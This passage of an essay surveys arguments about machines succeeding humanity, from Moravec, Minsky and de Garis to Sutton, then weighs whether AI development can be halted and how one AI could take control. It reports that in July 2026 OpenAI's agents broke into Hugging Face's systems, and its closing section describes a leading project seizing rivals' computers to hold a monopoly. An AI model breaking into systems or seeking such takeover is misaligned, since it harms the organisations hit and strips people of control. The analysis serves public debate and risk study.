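Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, reached a similar conclusion from the problem of ageing. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), he noted that average life spans had risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75, while the maximum had stayed near 115. He thought curing diseases one at a time wouldn't raise the maximum, because cells make random mistakes in more ways than the body can correct. People who wanted to live much longer would have to replace worn-out parts, eventually including every part of the brain, and would turn themselves into machines by doing so.

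He therefore saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them". Robots would inherit the Earth, he wrote, "but they will be our children".

Minsky's essay combines two futures. In one, a person gradually acquires new parts and goes on living. In the other, engineers build new minds that think a million times faster than people do. Someone might welcome both, but only the first would save that person's life. Moravec also used both ideas. His comparison of machines to our children makes death easier to accept, while his theory of identity implies that people needn't die at all.

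### The patient with the push button

In high school, Moravec asked a classmate at what point a person would stop being human if their neurons were replaced one at a time with artificial ones that did the same job. In *Mind Children* he turned the question into a story about a robot surgeon who replaces a patient's brain with programs, layer by layer. The patient stays awake and can press a button, as often as they like, to switch control between a small piece of tissue and the program that simulates it. The surgeon removes the tissue only once the patient is satisfied that nothing feels different. By the end the skull is empty and the old body dies, but in Moravec's telling the patient has moved to a new body without losing consciousness.

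Moravec used the operation to illustrate what he called pattern identity, which is much the same as Kurzweil's patternist view. On this view, a person is the pattern and process in their head and body, and the rest is "mere jelly". Moravec contrasted this with body identity, the view that a person survives only if their physical substance does. The argument is that one small replacement leaves the patient the same person, so any number of small replacements must too.

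Arguments of this form can fail. Removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but removing them all, one by one, doesn't. Moravec's case is stronger because the patient can think, remember and talk as well after the last step as before the first, whereas the heap visibly shrinks.

Penrose doubted that the patient would notice a loss. Much of the brain's outer layer works so subtly that the patient might not miss a small piece that failed. As the surgeon removed more, less of the conscious self would remain to notice, and awareness could disappear without anyone reporting it.

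The button is an even weaker test than this suggests, because it can reveal a bad simulation but would miss a loss of awareness if the simulation were good. If the program sends exactly the signals that the tissue would have sent, the rest of the brain behaves as before and the patient says "no difference", whatever has happened to their experience.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the best reply to the worry that awareness would fade during the operation, in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Halfway through, a patient whose awareness was fading would still sincerely describe bright colours and sharp pains. A rational person would then be badly wrong about their own experience, which Chalmers found hard to believe. His reply makes fading seem unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

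### Copies

A separate problem for pattern identity is that a computer can run the same program twice. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) suggested that voters might let a person leaving for space leave behind a copy altered to prefer staying on Earth. The two would soon have different memories and plans, so they would be two people. They can't both be the same person as the original, and the pattern gives no reason to choose one over the other.

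In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is whether someone in the future continues a person's memories, character and intentions, not whether the two are the same person. Two successors could both continue them. For someone who accepts this argument, an uploaded copy may be about as good as ordinary survival, but for someone who doesn't, uploading looks like the destruction of an individual and their replacement with "a reasonable facsimile", as Filiss described it in *Uploading*.

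Kurzweil's imagined copy, which tells the old Ray that he is no longer needed, is a good test of one's own view. If the old Ray then accepted a doctor's offer to kill him painlessly, he would lose only what had happened since the scan, according to the pattern view. Most people in his place would refuse. Their refusal shows how much they would have to accept to hold the pattern view, but it doesn't prove the view wrong, because humans evolved a fear of bodily death when minds could not be copied.

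It's also unclear how much information a copy would have to contain. Minsky cited experiments by the psychologist Thomas Landauer in which people retained no more than about two bits a second. At that rate, a person learning for twelve hours a day would retain about three billion bits in a hundred years, which would fit on a compact disc. But the brain has around a hundred trillion synapses, and Landauer measured only what people could reproduce in tests.

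Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought that people know a great deal they can't put into words. His example in *Künstliche Intelligenz als Endlösung der Menschenfrage* was a hand on the shoulder, which can be a lover's touch or the start of an arrest. He argued that a person has to have a shoulder, and to have lived with it, to understand this. A defender of the pattern view could answer that such experiences leave traces in the brain, which a good enough copy would include. Still, the example is a reason to expect the pattern to contain much more information than a compact disc can hold.

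### Would the successors be conscious?

Even a reader who cares nothing for human bodies might want the successors to have experiences. Penrose complained that Moravec took one controversial theory of the mind for granted, and set out three:

| View of the mind | What computers could do | Result if machines improve as Moravec expected |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness is a kind of computation | Everything a human mind does, consciously | Conscious machines surpass humans |
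| A computer could simulate the brain, but the simulation wouldn't be conscious | Everything a human mind does, without awareness | "Insentient robots" rule |
| The brain does something that no computer can | Calculate quickly, but never really understand | Humans continue to guide society |

Penrose held the third view. He attributed the second to the philosopher John Searle, who had promoted it for years, and found it disconcerting that Moravec didn't discuss it. If the second view is true, humanity could hand the planet to machines that do everything better but feel nothing, and nobody could tell from the outside. The third view was more reassuring, but less so now that AI systems prove new mathematical results. Penrose could still say that these systems don't understand the results, but they could displace people without understanding what they do.

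Minsky dismissed the objection. He wrote that books claiming to prove machines could never be conscious all assumed what they set out to prove, namely a "magical spark that has no detectable properties". He thought human minds work because they have many ways to represent a problem and can switch when one fails, and that anyone who saw a machine do the same would think it was conscious.

This is a good reply to people who say that machines can't think, but it doesn't help much with Penrose's second case, in which the machine thinks but may not feel anything. Moravec's reply has a similar gap. Platt reports that Moravec asked how anyone could prove that a robot wasn't conscious if it seemed to be and said so. But Moravec also expected companies to sell robots programmed to claim consciousness, and those robots would claim it whether or not it was true. If nobody can prove either side right,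 replacing every being known to be conscious with beings that might not be is a very large risk.

### A duty to create higher minds

De Garis's Cosmists, who want to build artilects, don't need the machines to resemble humans at all. De Garis gave their case in a series of short arguments in 2008, and its moral core is roughly this:

1. A human life lasts about 80 years in a universe that is billions of years old and has a trillion trillion stars.
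2. Artilects could understand, explore and reshape that universe on a scale humans never could.
3. Beings with greater powers are higher, and their existence is worth more.
4. Humanity should therefore serve as the stepping stone to them, even at great risk to itself.

Several of his other arguments, about human curiosity, a huge robot industry and military rivalry, are reasons to expect artilects rather than to want them.

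Size is a poor guide to worth in step 1, since an artilect as big as an asteroid is also tiny next to a trillion trillion stars. The argument depends mostly on step 3, which has odd consequences if taken literally. If worth rose in proportion to computing speed, which de Garis doesn't claim, a hand-held artilect would count for as much as 10²⁴ people, because he estimates that it would be 10²⁴ times as fast as a human brain. A one-in-a-trillion chance of building it would then be worth 10¹² human lives, over a hundred times the number of people alive. Few people would sacrifice everyone on Earth for that chance. If worth rises with intelligence, it is also hard to explain why a brilliant person's life shouldn't count for more than an ordinary person's.

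A milder version is more persuasive. Hardly anyone wishes that evolution had stopped with the apes, and most people think the world is richer for having music, mathematics and friendship. Minds greater than human ones might have experiences as far beyond ours as ours are beyond those of apes, and it would be a pity if they never existed. But having a good reason to create something doesn't automatically make it a duty, just as parents may hope for gifted children without being obliged to have as many as possible. It also doesn't justify endangering others.

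### What Weizenbaum feared

Weizenbaum, who was Jewish, had escaped from Nazi Germany as a boy in 1936. In February 1990 he lectured against *Mind Children* in Klagenfurt, Austria, under a title that translates as "Artificial intelligence as the final solution to the human question". He told the audience that he chose the title knowing that Austria had taken part in the murder of Europe's Jews. Platt later reported that Weizenbaum had called Moravec's book as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

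He didn't think Moravec's robots were technically possible, but he considered that question unimportant. He had read perhaps 25 reviews of the book, and he said that every one discussed whether the plan would work. He feared the idea itself, because if people came to believe that humanity was about to disappear anyway and that little would be lost, a nuclear war might not seem so bad to them.

Weizenbaum also recalled a seminar with Minsky some twenty years earlier, where someone asked which side people should take in a conflict between human beings and intelligence in the universe. By his account, he was the only one there who sided with humanity. This is one man's memory of a small group, but it suggests that some AI researchers held something like the Cosmist view long before de Garis named it.

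In an interview with Pörksen, in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, Weizenbaum explained the Nazi comparison more carefully. Moravec obviously wasn't a Nazi, but Weizenbaum thought that he and the Nazis both degraded actual humans and dreamed of a perfect new one. The Nazis called Jews vermin, which made it easier to murder them. Weizenbaum thought that calling the brain a "meat machine", Minsky's phrase, could also destroy respect for people. He accepted machine metaphors as useful simplifications and objected only to the claim that humans are nothing more than machines.

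The comparison is unfair to Moravec in one important way, because the Nazis set out to kill people, while Moravec wanted them to have a long and comfortable retirement and a place for their minds in whatever came next. The pattern view also does not make people worthless, since someone who believes it has every reason to protect the patterns. Weizenbaum's prediction about the idea's effect is also hard to check, and many scientists have thought of the brain as a machine without treating anyone worse.

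But he was right that an idea can do harm even if the technology fails, and that a forecast of human disappearance shouldn't be treated as purely technical. His other explanation, that male researchers build artificial life because they envy women's ability to bear children, is irrelevant to whether the researchers are right.

### Nobody asked the parents

De Garis's Terrans call the Cosmists "supremely selfish" because building artilects would endanger people who never agreed to it. Even someone who would gladly die for a higher being has no right to make that choice for other people. This objection doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness or identity.

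Platt asked Moravec about people who didn't want this kind of progress. Moravec replied, in effect, that they would get used to it, and added that the market would offer robots without forcing them on anybody. People would buy a robot that cleaned, then one that learned, then one that seemed to love them. But buying a cleaning robot is not agreeing to human extinction, and people who bought nothing would face the same outcome. In the same interview Moravec compared progress to natural evolution, which he said is "inflicted on people", a comparison that is hard to reconcile with free choice.

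Minsky had some evidence that people want different things. When he described his ideas to several groups and took informal polls, at least three quarters of the audience seemed to think that human lives were already long enough, while his scientist friends said they could use many centuries. He found the majority's attitude worrying, but it is also a reason not to let the scientists decide for everybody. Minsky asked who should choose how many mind-children to make and what they should be like, and he left the question open.

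### Two test cases

Suppose first that machines inherit human values completely. They are kind, curious and fond of music, and they are conscious. Humans have died out.

Moravec and Minsky would regard replacement by machines that share human values as close to the best possible outcome. Cosmists would accept it too, though they would be just as happy with greater minds that had no human values. On the pattern view, everyone could survive if their minds were uploaded and lived on among the machines. But if the machines only share those people's values, everyone has died, just as a teacher dies even if her pupils remember every lesson. The pattern view therefore supports uploading but not replacement by other machines, however admirable they are.

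How the humans died also matters. If they lived full lives and chose to have no children, nobody was wronged, though something might still be lost. If the machines killed them painlessly, it is hard to see how the machines kept human values, because nearly every human moral code forbids killing one's parents for their property.

In the second case, billions of humans live in comfort for as long as they like, but machines make every important decision and no vote can change that. Nobody dies, so the arguments about identity hardly apply. Moravec called his version of this life "paradise with plumbing", although his retired humans kept the vote. Cosmists would have no complaint as long as the artilects were free to grow. Weizenbaum would deny that humans lose dignity merely because machines are cleverer, since he told Pörksen that what a computer can do is no measure of a human being.

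Some people would object to a comfortable life that depended on machines only because the comfort might end, and a guarantee of the machines' goodwill would satisfy them. Others would object even with that guarantee because they couldn't influence what happened to them, as an adult might resent even a devoted guardian. Losing the comfort would be worse for people who care most about human lives, but having no influence could be worse for someone who thinks that humanity's purpose is to shape its own future.

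### Defenders of succession since 2023

These views have moved from a few books into the AI industry. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, reports an AI researcher's account of a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told his guests they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically. The story is second-hand, but more influential people have defended succession under their own names.

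The best known is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on reinforcement learning, which trains machines through reward. In *AI Succession*, a 2023 talk, he argued that people should prepare for machine successors instead of resisting them. He set out his reasoning in four steps in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: humanity has no single authority that could decide the matter; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power. In his view, people can then choose whether to regard the machines as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear.

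The four steps, if they hold, show only that succession will happen. To argue that it would be good, Sutton relies on much the same child analogy as Moravec. He told Patel that he would like the change to be voluntary, which partly answers the objection about consent, but it's hard to see how one person could decline a change in who runs the world.

Robin Hanson, who had criticized Vinge in 1998, defended a related position in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). He argued that our biological descendants will also change and may end up with values that people today would find alien. Someone who accepts this needs a reason to object when the descendants are artificial. The challenge is fair, but one answer is that biological change usually takes many generations and lets each influence the next, whereas a rapid takeover could end that process.

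Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, sets a higher standard than Sutton. In his essay *A Worthy Successor*, he asks for a machine so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. It would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new powers. Faggella doubts that competing companies would produce such a machine, so he wants governments to coordinate before anyone builds one. Requiring consciousness addresses Penrose's warning about insentient robots, but nobody has a reliable test for consciousness.

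In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, asks why people are drawn to the idea of machines replacing humanity. He argues that it is painful to believe that one's work might end humanity, and that seeing the end as noble or inevitable relieves the pain. This could explain why the idea spreads among people who build AI, although a comforting belief can still be true. The view that replacement would be a loss is open to the same suspicion, since humans have an obvious motive for believing that the universe would be worse without them.

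## Whether the development could be stopped

Moravec, Vinge, de Garis and Kurzweil all doubted that anyone could prevent machines from replacing humans, and each gave competition as a reason.

Vinge made the strongest claim, that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear" of it. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law or custom against it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

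De Garis thought defence ministries would be the main obstacle to stopping development. In his 1989 essay, he expected military powers to say they couldn't risk stopping, in case the other side built smarter robot soldiers. By 2008 he had the American and Chinese militaries in mind, and he cited the economic momentum of a huge artificial-brain industry as a further obstacle.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that if the United States alone gave up technological development, it would soon fall to Soviet military power or to the economic success of its trading partners. In his 1993 essay, he described what drives development on a smaller scale. Robots then had only a few profitable jobs, such as painting and welding cars, but those jobs encouraged the research that would lead to better robots.

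Kurzweil expected human-level machines to come from "millions of small advances", each of which pays for itself, rather than from a single project that could be stopped. He thought that people would have to repeal capitalism to prevent these advances.

The four versions share an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each advance gives an advantage to whoever has it.
2. If one company or country holds back, a rival can make the same advance.
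3. Nobody can enforce an agreement to hold back.
4. So somebody goes ahead, and the others have to follow.

### Stopping alone and stopping together

Vinge argued that banning the machines only ensures that someone else builds them first. This argument works well against a ban in one country, because another country can build them. But he also applied it to a world in which every government fears the machines, where it is much less clear who that "someone else" would be.

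Moravec treated whether people could stop the development and whether they should as separate questions. He thought it unlikely that all of humanity would give up progress together, but his main argument was that people shouldn't, because standing still would leave them exposed to natural disasters.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the two cases can differ. Suppose two rival countries can each build a superior machine or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one builds and the machine obeys, the builder gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both build and the machines obey, each gets 1. With probability *q* the machines don't obey, and then both countries lose 6, whoever built them.

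| Choices (illustration only) | Value to the first country if *q* is 5% | Value if *q* is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| First builds, rival holds back | 3.5 | 1 |
| First holds back, rival builds | −0.3 | −1.8 |
| Both build | 0.65 | −1.1 |

If the rival builds, the first country does better by building too, even if the danger is 30%, so neither country has reason to stop alone. If the rival holds back, the best choice depends on the danger. At 5%, building is still slightly better, so an agreement would need some way to punish cheats. At 30%, holding back is better, and each country would willingly keep the agreement as long as it could see that the other was keeping it. Holding back becomes the better choice when the danger rises above 10%, the point where 4 − 10*q* = 3.

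So fear could make an agreement last, though Vinge thought it would make no difference. But both governments have to feel it. A government that puts the danger at 5% has a reason to cheat on one that puts it at 30%. The number of countries able to build the machine also matters. If each has a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all comply is 77% with five countries and 8% with fifty.

The example assumes that a second builder adds no danger. If racing made both countries careless and raised the risk from 30% to more than 40%, a country would do better to hold back even when its rival went ahead.

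### What the winner would get

Kurzweil had seen the commercial advantage of better technology when one of his companies sold speech recognition software. The previous version sold for perhaps a quarter of the current version's price, and customers wouldn't take the version before that even for free. The three surviving companies stayed very close to each other in quality, while some that fell behind went out of business. A company in such a market can hardly stop development on its own.

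Shulman (2011) pointed out that drones had taken on much larger roles without greatly disturbing the balance between leading militaries, because a country that lags slightly can still deter attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. He expected a lead to matter far more during an intelligence explosion. If a new generation of technology takes two years, a rival six months behind is a quarter of a generation behind, but it would fall six generations behind if the leader began to produce one every month.

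That advantage goes to the builder only if the builder can control the machine. Vinge argued that a superhuman machine wouldn't be humankind's tool. If he was right, competition gives people a reason to build every machine short of that level, but someone who understood the danger would gain nothing by building a superhuman one.

People might go past the last safe advance by mistake. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, expects a messy series of small improvements that gradually blurs the line between today's narrower systems and machines with general intelligence. The small advances Kurzweil describes carry the same danger, because each one is profitable and none is obviously the last safe one. This makes accidents more likely. Better tests of what machines can do might help prevent them, but tests wouldn't help if competition made the outcome unavoidable.

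### Bill Joy's proposal

The best-known call to stop is *Why the future doesn't need us* by Joy (2000), the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy recalled that a conversation with Kurzweil in 1998 first alarmed him. He then read Moravec's *Robot*, which compares humans facing robots in a free market to South American marsupials, most of which died out within a few thousand years of meeting mammals from the north.

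Joy was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products could copy themselves. One robot or microbe could become many, while a bomb explodes only once. He also expected that individuals or small groups could misuse these technologies with knowledge alone, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information.

Joy thought the only realistic choice was what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He considered two other ways out. People could move into space, but most would be left behind, and the danger might follow the rest. Engineers could build defences, such as Eric Drexler's idea of a nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere, but Joy thought that such a system might attack the biosphere itself.

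Joy knew this would be hard to enforce. In 1945 governments could separate military from commercial nuclear work reasonably well, and radioactivity was easy to measure. The new technologies were mostly commercial, so inspectors would have to visit companies on an unprecedented scale and also monitor research online. He proposed new protection for trade secrets, so that companies could let inspectors in safely, and an ethical code for scientists, who would have to report violations even if they suffered greatly for it. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

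Joy also said that limits on research are harder to verify when forbidden work is harder to tell from permitted work. By this rule, limits on AI would be hard to verify. An inspector could look for nanotechnology that copies itself, but copying does not mark a program as dangerous, since anyone can copy any program. The same computers can also run a weather forecast or train a dangerous machine. Joy was much clearer about why people should stop than about which AI research they should give up.

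### The replies to Joy

Kurzweil took the dangers seriously and often defended Joy against critics who thought that such technologies were a century away. But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) rejected the remedy of giving up whole fields. He argued that this would deny treatment to people with cancer and would be "economic suicide" for any company or country that tried it. He also argued that a government could not cancel nanotechnology like a single project, because it followed from the shrinking of components in every industry. In his view, a broad ban would push the work underground, where the least responsible people, such as terrorists, would have all the expertise.

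Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, which gives up only specific dangerous designs. One example was the Foresight Institute's guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Another was a design in which such a machine must get its instructions from a secure central server each time it makes a copy. Both examples come from nanotechnology, and an equally clear line is hard to find in AI.

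Kurzweil's warning that a ban would drive development underground is hard to reconcile with his own theory of progress. If tens of thousands of commercial projects drive technology forward, outlaws who can't advertise, hire openly or sell their products should advance much more slowly. The warning is convincing for a microbe that a small laboratory could make, but less so for anything that needs an entire industry.

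Kurzweil took some comfort from computer viruses, which do damage worth less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefits of computers. He conceded that they don't normally kill anyone, but argued that people would respond far more intensely to something that did. They probably would, but the defences against viruses improved through thousands of failures, and people might not survive the first failure with a superior machine.

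Max More, who had debated Vinge in 1998, argued against trying to enforce relinquishment. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he asked how anybody could stop every company, government and hidden group when governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons technology. He called relinquishment a utopian fantasy that coercion would turn into a frightening dystopia.

Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, objected that people can't judge technologies in advance. According to Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he pointed out that people can't even say whether cars have been good for society on balance. This is a stronger objection to a permanent ban than to a delay, since people could use a delay to learn more and could end it if they had been wrong.

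### How well would enforcement have to work?

More's nuclear example is less discouraging than he suggested. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Controls did not stop the spread, but they seem to have slowed it a great deal.

AI is now easier to monitor in one respect than Joy or de Garis expected, because inspectors would know where to start. Companies train the most capable systems on tens of thousands of specialised chips in huge data centres. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the advanced chips, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

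This advantage could fade as programs become more efficient. If the next seven years brought another 700-fold gain in training efficiency, like the one since GPT-2, a system that takes 70,000 chips to train today would take only 100. Limits on hardware would then weaken every year, unless they also slowed research into better methods.

The argument that somebody will one day build superhuman machines gives no reason to hurry, and a ban could be worthwhile even if it eventually fails. If there is a 2% chance each year that somebody breaks the ban, the chance of a breach within fifty years is 64%, but the average delay is fifty years. People could use that time to learn how to control the machines. Vinge admitted that he would sometimes feel more comfortable watching the arrival of superhuman minds from a distance of a thousand years instead of twenty.

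### A skeleton world government

In 1989 de Garis thought that only a world state could enforce a worldwide ban on artilects, and he didn't expect one to form within the 20 to 50 years he allowed for building them. But he thought the artilect question alone was a strong reason to establish "a skeleton world government" within a generation. He suggested that global telecommunications and a common world language might make this less naive than it sounded. Both have largely arrived since, but no world government has formed.

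He was also unsure that a ban should be permanent. He suggested it might be only a moratorium, because humanity could have a duty to begin the next stage of evolution.

A world government might not be necessary, since an international agency could take on this one task. American officials proposed such an agency for nuclear energy in the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946. As Joy recounts, the agency was to take over dangerous nuclear work from individual countries to prevent a secret arms race without an armed world government. The United States put a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations that June, but the two main powers didn't trust each other enough to agree. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both countries had tested hydrogen bombs.

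Nuclear weapons are the most worrying precedent for AI because they gave their owners an advantage, and rivals found them very hard to give up. Agreements limited their numbers and testing, but only after the arms race had begun.

De Garis's later forecast also weakens his claim that nobody could stop. If the global government that de Garis expected before the artilect war existed and worked, there would be no rival defence ministries to keep the research going. (A single world authority carries its own danger, since his Terrans use it to begin a massacre.)

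### Biological weapons and human cloning

Joy's main example of successful restraint was biological weapons. The United States gave them up in 1969 without waiting for other countries, most of which later joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Joy explained the decision as self-interest. The weapons took enormous effort to develop, but hostile countries and terrorists could easily copy them once they existed, so the United States was safer if nobody developed them.

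So a country can stop alone if an advance would help its enemies more than itself. But the United States still had nuclear weapons and gave up little military power. An AI company or government that stopped would lose products, research and perhaps military strength. The comparison best fits a machine that its builder can't control, because such a machine would endanger its builder too.

The convention also shows the risk of an agreement that nobody checks. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly expanding its own weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The Russian government didn't admit to the programme until 1992. Even so, no country has fought a large biological war, so the treaty may have strengthened an existing reluctance to use such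 weapons.

Human cloning suggests that restraint can work without a world government or even a global treaty. In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the sheep Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and dozens of countries then banned the cloning of babies. Chinese researchers cloned monkeys two decades later, which suggests that the technical barrier could be overcome, but there is still no verified case of a cloned child. Scientists' disapproval probably helped, though it doesn't always suffice. In 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

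Human cloning resembles AI in that a few skilled people could break the rules. However, a cloned child takes about twenty years to grow up and gives no country an advantage over its rivals, so hardly anybody has a strong motive to cheat. Cloning and biological weapons are evidence that governments can give up a technology, but not that they can give up one as profitable as AI.

### Pauses and accords in 2025 and 2026

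Official policy has often followed the four writers' reasoning about competition. In February 2025, about sixty countries, including China, signed a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain refused. That July, the White House titled its AI plan *Winning the Race*.

Anthropic's change to its safety policy fits even more closely with the argument that nobody can stop alone. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

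Yet OpenAI did stop some of its work unilaterally. In July 2026 its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's own account, the company paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. After further incidents in September, OpenAI said it would pause training, testing and operation with tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI will resume training only when it is confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a new model.

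These pauses are evidence against the strictest version of the argument, in which competition leaves a company no choice. But they responded to particular failures, and OpenAI intends to resume. Its competitors also kept going. According to 9to5Google, Google announced a new frontier model on 30 September, within a week of OpenAI's second pause.

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and the news agency ANI reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. The other two proposals need willing partners, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat, though he said that Meta had delayed one of its own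 models over safety concerns.

On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reports that it is voluntary and has no legal force. Its terms cover how companies check their work and do not limit what they may build. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

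Axios reports that on 25 September the United States announced regular talks with China, the rival de Garis singled out, and a channel for AI incidents. The channel doesn't restrain either side, but it might help them build the trust that inspections would require. Moscow and Washington signed their first treaty limiting the number of nuclear missiles nine years after they set up their hotline in 1963. The United States and China haven't yet tried to limit superior machines together, so the events of 2026 provide much more evidence about whether companies can stop alone than about whether countries could stop together.

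## The later idea that a single AI could take control

Moravec, Vinge, de Garis and Kurzweil used competition to explain why nobody would stop building superior machines, but paid little attention to whether one competitor might win permanently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI, or the group that controls it, could get so far ahead that everyone else would have to accept its decisions. His idea is about as old as some of their main texts. The posts collected by Finney and colleagues include a September 1998 joke about Bostrom's "singleton thesis", made a year before Moravec's *Robot* came out.

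### Singletons and decisive leads

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also control the major features of its territory, such as taxes and who gets which land.

Many kinds of world order could fit this definition, including a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist. Even a moral code might count, if its followers favoured each other so consistently that everyone else had a reason to join them. A singleton might enforce only a few basic rules and otherwise leave people alone. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

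However, a world government isn't always a singleton. Bostrom excluded any government on Earth with independent space colonies within reach. Moravec's voters would not form a singleton even if they united, because they can't control the Exes. The world government that de Garis's Terrans seize wouldn't be a singleton either while armed Cosmists could threaten it.

One way to create a singleton is to get far enough ahead of everyone else. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Katja Grace summarised his chapter on the subject for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7* (2014).

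It is hard to tell whether a lead was decisive, even decades later. One member of Grace's group suggested that the United States may have had such an advantage just after 1945 without using it, because it could have bombed Soviet cities and built more bombs while the Soviet Union was recovering. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, so losing a few more cities wouldn't have crippled it.

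A singleton can also form without anyone having a decisive lead, for example through treaties. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one. His main evidence was the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. But this forecast has no date and doesn't require AI, so it gives little support to the idea that a single AI project will take over.

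### Four premises

The argument that one AI could take control needs all of the following premises:

1. One project gets ahead of the others.
2. Its lead widens before its rivals catch up.
3. Its greater capability gives it power over everyone else.
4. It uses this power with a single set of aims.

The four earlier authors accepted only some of them:

| Premise | Moravec | Vinge | De Garis | Kurzweil |
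|---|---|---|---|---|
| One project gets ahead | Denies | Leaves open | Accepts in one scenario | Denies |
| Its lead widens | Denies | Leaves open | Leaves open | Denies |
| Capability becomes power | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| The leader has unified aims | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Denies |

Moravec expected many companies to compete on roughly equal terms, with an antitrust rule to split any that grew too large. There is no such rule in space, but parasites might have a similar effect. Moravec expected them to evolve among the Exes, many starting out as component parts of larger beings, so an Ex the size of a planet might have trouble controlling its own parts. This is probably the best reason in his account to doubt that one machine could rule forever.

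Vinge left most of the premises open on purpose, writing in his 1998 reply that the form of the world after the singularity was "not at all specified or restricted". De Garis imagined a secret Cosmist colony that gets ahead of everyone on Earth, but he changed his mind about which side would have the better technology. He also thought nobody could predict what the artilects would want.

Kurzweil expected progress to come from a great many projects, and poorer people to get new technology after shorter and shorter delays. Power would then be spread among billions of people who had merged with machines and had different aims. Yet he also believed that the civilisation with the most advanced technology prevails, so if he was wrong about the delays, his own view implies that whoever was ahead would prevail.

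All four writers thought that greater capability brings power, but none accepted the whole argument that a single AI could take control. That idea is therefore a separate forecast. Evidence that the leading projects remain close in capability would count against it, but not against Moravec's forecast.

### Why speed alone doesn't give a monopoly

A fast takeoff would not necessarily put one project in charge, because if every project speeds up equally, the leader doesn't get further ahead in relative terms.

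When two projects double their capability at the same rate, the leader's advantage depends on how many doublings behind the follower is. If both double every year and one is six months behind, the leader is always 2^(6/12), or about 1.4, times as capable as the follower. If both doubled every month instead, a six-month delay would give a ratio of 2⁶ = 64, which might well be decisive. But faster progress could also make copying faster, and if the follower were only half a month behind, the ratio would be about 1.4 again.

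The result is different if each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose that capability grows in proportion to

1/(*T* − *t*),

where *t* is the number of months that have passed and *T* is the month in which the formula reaches infinity. Let *T* be 24 for the leader and 30 for the follower. The leader's first doubling takes twelve months, the next takes six, and the one after that takes three.

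| Month (illustration only) | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader's capability divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 21 | 8 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 23 | 24 | 3.4 | 7 |

The follower is six months behind throughout, so in month 23 it has reached the level that the leader reached in month 17. The lead matters more over time because the leader gets more done in each of those six months. According to Katja Grace, Bostrom made a similar point in his book, that even if a second project takes off before the first has finished, it might still be far inferior when the first reaches superintelligence.

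Real machines can't become infinitely capable, so the leader's growth has to slow at some point. If it then levels off, the follower catches up about six months later. A widening lead is therefore temporary, and to turn it into a lasting monopoly, the leader would have to stop its rivals before they catch up, for instance by taking control of their computers.

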